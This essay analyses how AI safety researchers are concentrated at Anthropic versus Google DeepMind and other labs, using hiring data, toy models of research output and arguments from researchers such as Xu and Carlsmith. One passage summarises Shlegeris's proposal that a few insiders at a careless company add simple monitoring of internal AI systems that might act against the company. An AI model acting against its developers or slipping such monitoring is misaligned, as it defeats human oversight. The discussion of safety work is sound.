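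Olson's count of safety staff at the four companies is more than half the count of technical safety researchers worldwide a year earlier, but the two counts are probably based on different definitions of safety work. Mentat points out that Olson's figure has no clear definition. Kokotajlo thought that only about 16 of OpenAI's original AGI safety staff remained in August 2024. Unless OpenAI has hired extremely fast since then, Olson must have included many people whom Kokotajlo would have left out, such as staff who deal with the misuse of current products.

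One participant in an online argument about Anthropic's influence on effective altruism claimed that more than half of the movement's "talent-weighted" safety people work at Anthropic. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good, and has supplied many long-term safety researchers. Another participant was sceptical of the claim, especially if the count included people in non-technical jobs. The first replied that the figure was around 55% and came from spreadsheets made over several years.

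Olson's numbers do not support a share that high for the field as a whole. Even if all 170 of the remaining people worked at Anthropic, they would equal only 28% of the 600 technical researchers. The claim could still be true of effective altruists, since they are only part of the field, and the weighting could account for the rest. For example, if 30 of 100 researchers work at one company and each of those 30 counts as three ordinary researchers, the company has 90 points out of 160, or 56%. The participant did not explain the weights, so nobody else can check the result.

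A leader of METR, defending METR against the charge that it had taken too many people from other safety work, listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had previously worked full-time on technical safety elsewhere. The leader expected the list to contain about two mistakes. Twenty-one of the 30 had spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other nine had come from universities or nonprofits. The list includes Leike, as well as Olah, Carter and Olsson, who had all worked at Google Brain.

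Most of these people would presumably have done safety research elsewhere if Anthropic did not exist, so the field did not gain 30 researchers when Anthropic hired them. Another participant thought Anthropic had greatly reduced the supply of experienced researchers for everyone else, and that Google DeepMind had moderately reduced it. By that account, the nonprofits may have lost more than Google has from researchers gathering at a few companies.

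### Who moved in 2025 and 2026

Recent reports of people leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic suggest that the concentration is increasing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Those figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people at ten AI companies. It counted research scientists, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, but not managers or people without technical jobs. The published figures do not separate safety researchers from people who build models, so they cannot show what share of the departing safety staff went to Anthropic.

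Google DeepMind is also still growing. According to Zeki, it hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to one. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research staff has grown by 152% a year, and a company growing that fast will have a high ratio almost regardless of what its staff think of it.

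Nolan also reports a net loss of specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, because they made up 19.2% of those who left and 15.6% of those who joined. But those are shares of two groups of different sizes. If 100 people left and 200 joined, about 19 such specialists left and about 31 arrived, a net gain of about 12. Google's safety team could likewise lose well-known people and still grow.

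An earlier figure has the same kind of problem. Fortune (2025) reported that almost 11 people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. The figure came from a report on technology hiring by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, which warned that some of the imbalance was to be expected because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff. A difference in size alone can produce such a ratio. If a lab with 5,000 engineers and a lab with 500 each lose 2% of their engineers to the other, 100 people move one way and ten the other, even though engineers at both are equally likely to switch.

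Most of the named people who left Google build models. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* confirms the two most prominent moves of June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and helped invent the type of network behind today's chatbots, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. None of the four is known for safety research. The best-known safety researcher to move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in this period is Carlini, who left in March 2025 and initially planned to stay at Anthropic for a year.

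These moves could still matter for safety. According to Axios, top researchers choosing an employer consider whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. They also consider money, though Fortune (2026) doubted that it explained Shazeer's and Jumper's decisions. If model builders who care about responsible leadership keep leaving Google, its safety team will have fewer sympathetic colleagues among the people whose help it needs. There is no data on whether this is happening.

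### The case for sending more researchers to Google

Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, opened the debate in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*. He argued that Google DeepMind could plausibly build the most capable models because it has many talented people and owns its computers. Anthropic rents its computing power, and could be in trouble if a supplier such as Amazon decided to compete with it and stopped renting to it. Xu concluded that safety researchers should want Google to have a strong safety department, whatever they think of Google.

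Xu did not expect researchers to bring this about through their own choices. Anthropic has a stronger safety culture, which makes it more pleasant for safety researchers, so people may choose it even when they would do more good elsewhere. Xu had also heard second-hand that many joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind at all. Some might have ruled out Google DeepMind because they wanted to live near San Francisco, but Xu pointed out that Google had recently started a safety team there. Xu named only one member of that team, Alex Turner, who has since resigned.

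The prediction about capable models has not held up very well either. In August 2026 Axios reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that significantly advanced the state of the art. But Google has since released Gemini 4, and the argument does not depend on Google being ahead, because a company that is a few months behind and has an enormous number of users can still do great harm with an unsafe model.

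One commenter replied that strong researchers may benefit from working together, because they can learn from each other and get better criticism of their work. The commenter also guessed, without giving figures, that Anthropic gives each safety researcher more computing power than Google does, which would let the same researcher run bigger experiments there.

Xu had already conceded that Google's bureaucracy might make researchers less productive, but thought this mattered mainly if they affected the world through their own research. Xu thought this possible but not especially plausible, and put more weight on influence inside the company. The commenter who had defended working together thought productivity probably mattered more, and did not think Google was clearly the better choice even for influence, because Google DeepMind is much bigger than Anthropic and so harder to change. Another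 commenter, who had spent tens of hours learning about both companies and trying to influence them, thought Anthropic's culture was not yet good enough but could become so, while Google DeepMind was beyond repair. This commenter thought it valuable for the world to have at least one good lab.

One of Google's defenders noted that Hassabis had supported an international AI research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that Google DeepMind's governance staff had written about international cooperation, which Anthropic had barely discussed. But the same person wondered how much Hassabis's opinions counted when Google controlled the lab. That doubt looks stronger now, because Google signed the Pentagon contract despite months of internal lobbying, and Nolan reports that Hassabis said in August he would give up day-to-day control of the lab.

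One commenter thought the answer depended on whether safety at a lab is an "O-ring" or a "Swiss-cheese" process. In an O-ring process, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one faulty part makes the whole system fail. In a Swiss-cheese process, several imperfect safeguards are layered like slices of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

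Suppose a lab has five safety tasks, and its small team gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must go right, as in the O-ring case, the lab is safe only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A thinly spread team then achieves almost nothing, so it makes sense to give at least one lab enough people to do everything well. If one success is enough, as in the Swiss-cheese case, the lab fails only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), and a few people at every lab can do a lot of good. Real labs are probably somewhere in between. A monitor that catches misuse helps even if other safeguards are weak, but not much if the company ignores its warnings.

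### One hundred researchers in two labs

The arguments for working together and for spreading out lead to different answers. Suppose, for example, that the field has only two labs and 100 equally good safety researchers, who could be split 90 and 10 or 50 and 50.

Suppose a lab's research output is n^a, where n is its number of safety researchers. If a is less than 1, each extra person adds less than the one before, perhaps because the first few take the best projects. If a is more than 1, people make one another more productive. The table also includes a case where only the lab with fewer safety researchers matters, because a disaster is most likely to start there. In that case, the lab is measured by headcount.

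| Assumption | 90 and 10 | 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Output is the square root of headcount (a = 0.5) | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| Output is headcount to the power 1.2 | 237 | 219 |
| Only the weaker lab counts | 10 | 50 |

The numbers can be compared only within a row. The even split produces about 12% more research with diminishing returns, while the uneven split produces about 8% more with increasing returns. Both differences are small compared with the one in the last row, where the even split is five times as good. How productive researchers are together may therefore matter less than whether the weakest lab determines the danger. Someone who believes it does should favour spreading researchers out unless the gains from working together are enormous.

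The value of adding a researcher to a safety team probably depends on the team's size. OpenAI's safety team had two people in July 2017. At that size, a third person can make possible a project that two could not have managed, and *AI Safety via Debate* had three authors, all at OpenAI. Three researchers working alone at different companies would have found that paper harder to write. It is much less obvious that adding one person to a team of 200 raises its output per person. The moves from Google Brain between 2016 and 2018 could therefore have helped the field even if the same moves today would not.

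### How much inventors gain from clusters

Economists have tried to measure the effect of gathering researchers together in other fields. Enrico Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021) used American patents from 1971 to 2007 to compare how many patents the same person produced in cities with more or fewer inventors in the same field. A 10% larger cluster was associated with roughly 0.7% more patents per inventor each year.

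Moretti found no sign that inventors' output was rising before they moved to a big cluster. Such a rise would have suggested that they moved because their careers were already taking off, which would make the cluster look more useful than it is. He also studied Rochester, New York, where the cluster of inventors shrank by about half as digital cameras led to the collapse of Kodak, the photography company. Rochester inventors who worked outside photography for other companies became about a fifth less productive relative to inventors elsewhere. That is far more than the general estimate would predict, so Rochester's wider decline may have contributed.

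If each person's output rises in proportion to n^0.07, a lab's total output is n^1.07. The 90 and 10 split then produces 135.1 and the even split 131.5, a difference of less than 3%. The exponent of 1.2 in the table therefore assumes a larger benefit from concentration than this calculation does.

Moretti's clusters are also metropolitan areas, and San Francisco and Silicon Valley are in the same one, so Amodei and Olah stayed in the same cluster when they went from Google to OpenAI. On this evidence, the move should not have helped them by putting more inventors nearby. Any gain had to come from sharing an employer, which lets people use the same code and discuss unpublished results.

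Those advantages are real, but there is little evidence that they are large. Waldinger found no sign that German scientists became less productive when they lost good colleagues in their own departments. But scientists in the 1930s could read almost everything their field produced, whereas AI companies keep many results to themselves, so having good colleagues at the same company matters more.

### What the weaker lab can get from papers

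Publishing changes the two-lab example because a lab can use research it did not do. If each lab can use its own output plus a share s of the other's, then with increasing returns, the weaker lab in the uneven pair has about 16 of its own plus s times the larger lab's 221. Each lab in the even pair has about 109 of its own plus s times the other's 109.

If nobody publishes anything, s is 0, and the weaker lab has 16 under the uneven split and 109 under the even one. If both labs can use everything, s is 1, and each has the field's whole output, 237 under the uneven split and 219 under the even one. So with complete sharing, even the weaker lab does better when most researchers are at its rival. But the two splits are equally good for it when

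16 + 221s = 109 + 109s

which gives an s of about 0.83. The weaker lab has to be able to use more than five-sixths of the other's research before concentration helps it. With Moretti's exponent the share rises to about 94%. With diminishing returns, concentration never helps the weaker lab, however much the other publishes.

Other labs may get much of the benefit of some research from published papers. Google DeepMind released its own sparse autoencoders for free the year after Anthropic's work made them popular. But Neel Nanda, who led that effort, had worked on Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, so this example doesn't show how well papers alone spread research between labs.

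Companies also publish less than they used to. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI to stop competitors from benefiting. Papers exposing weaknesses in a product, which are often safety papers, had also reportedly become harder to publish. If OpenAI and Anthropic do the same, Google will be able to use less of its former researchers' work.

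For work on a particular product, s is close to 0. Probes were a published method, but Google's own engineers still had to add them to the released versions of Gemini. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, Conmy was one of the main engineers who first added them.

### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagined a company much worse than Google, one whose leaders are in a hurry and do not take seriously the risk that their AI systems might act against them. About ten employees do take it seriously. They cannot slow the company down, but they can make changes that take few resources and cause their colleagues little trouble, such as simple monitoring of the AI systems the company uses internally. Shlegeris thought that even this could reduce the risk considerably, and that outsiders could help by developing methods that such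 a small group could use.

If Shlegeris is right, the first ten safety researchers at a company are worth much more than another ten at a lab that already has a hundred. That supports Xu's general argument for spreading researchers across labs, but not sending them to Google in particular, since Google DeepMind's long-term safety team already had 30 to 50 people in 2024. By Olson's count, xAI is the most neglected of the four companies, with two or three safety researchers.

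However, a careless company may refuse to hire such people, or may hire and ignore them. The measures also have to remain a small burden on the company. Turner could not change Google's Pentagon contract, and ten people at a more reckless company would have even less chance in a dispute like that. They would influence only technical details, though that would still have some value.

### Whether the gathering sped up AI

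Some critics think the number of researchers at each lab is a minor question. They argue that the people who gathered at OpenAI and later founded Anthropic sped up AI development so much that no safety research of theirs could make up for it. At OpenAI, Amodei and several colleagues built larger and larger GPT models and presented this partly as safety work. Anthropic then competed with OpenAI to build the best models.

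An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the critics' factual claims were wrong and that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee said they "would have quit and spoken out years ago otherwise", but relied partly on information that isn't public, so outsiders can't fully check the reply. An early investor argued that refusing to invest would have changed little because Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. That may excuse the investor, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the founders, who could have chosen not to start a company.

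In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith, who was about to join the company, agrees that its researchers have helped to speed up AI, and gives Amodei's work on early GPT models as an example. He also notes some evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier, though it later did push it. Carlsmith thinks the company's reluctance was genuine, because it made real sacrifices to hold back for a time. He also thinks some people in AI safety are too scrupulous about avoiding any work that might make AI more capable.

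The forum post *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* is an April Fools' joke, as its last line reveals, so it is not evidence of a movement to leave. It takes the same criticism further by urging researchers to quit and set up a safer lab, owned by a nonprofit whose board can fire the chief executive. OpenAI's founders designed OpenAI this way. The joke is that safety researchers have already followed this plan twice, and each time the new lab, which was meant to be more careful than the last, became another competitor.

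The departures of 2016 to 2018 may have harmed Google's safety research indirectly, by strengthening the competitors that made Google more secretive. Google DeepMind restricted its publications to keep rivals from using them, and Carlini left partly because of restrictions on publishing. This argument depends on several causal steps, though, and OpenAI would probably have become a serious rival without Amodei and Olah, since it had Sutskever, a great deal of money, and many other people who wanted to build large models.

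### One researcher's decision to join

Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic show how safety researchers can keep gathering at a few companies even when they dislike that concentration. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety work, studying how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe. Anthropic hired him to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should think and behave.

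Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic was already taking too much of the field's talent. People who work in one place may come to think alike and may hesitate to criticise their employer, and if the company goes wrong, so does a large part of the field. He decided that this job suited his skills much better than the alternatives and saw some benefit in having more colleagues who shared his concerns, but wrote that beyond that he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

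Each person who reasons this way may be right about their own case. A new employee benefits from good colleagues at once, while the loss to Google, a nonprofit or a government affects people the employee may never meet. If many researchers make the same choice for the same good reasons, the field can become more concentrated than any of them would have wanted. Xu made a similar point about the attractions of Anthropic's culture.

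Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith tried to protect his freedom to write publicly. The company agreed that he could write about AI without its approval unless he was writing about his own work there. He used that freedom in the same essay, putting the chance that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's future at more than 10% and writing that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Not everyone at Anthropic will have negotiated similar terms, and Carlsmith acknowledged that social pressure can restrain people even when no rule does.

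He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it, but he adds that this comparison can mislead unless it accounts for what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Some might have stayed at OpenAI or gone to universities, and a few might have returned to Google. But Nanda would not have learned interpretability from Olah at Anthropic, and Google might have waited longer for someone to restart that research.
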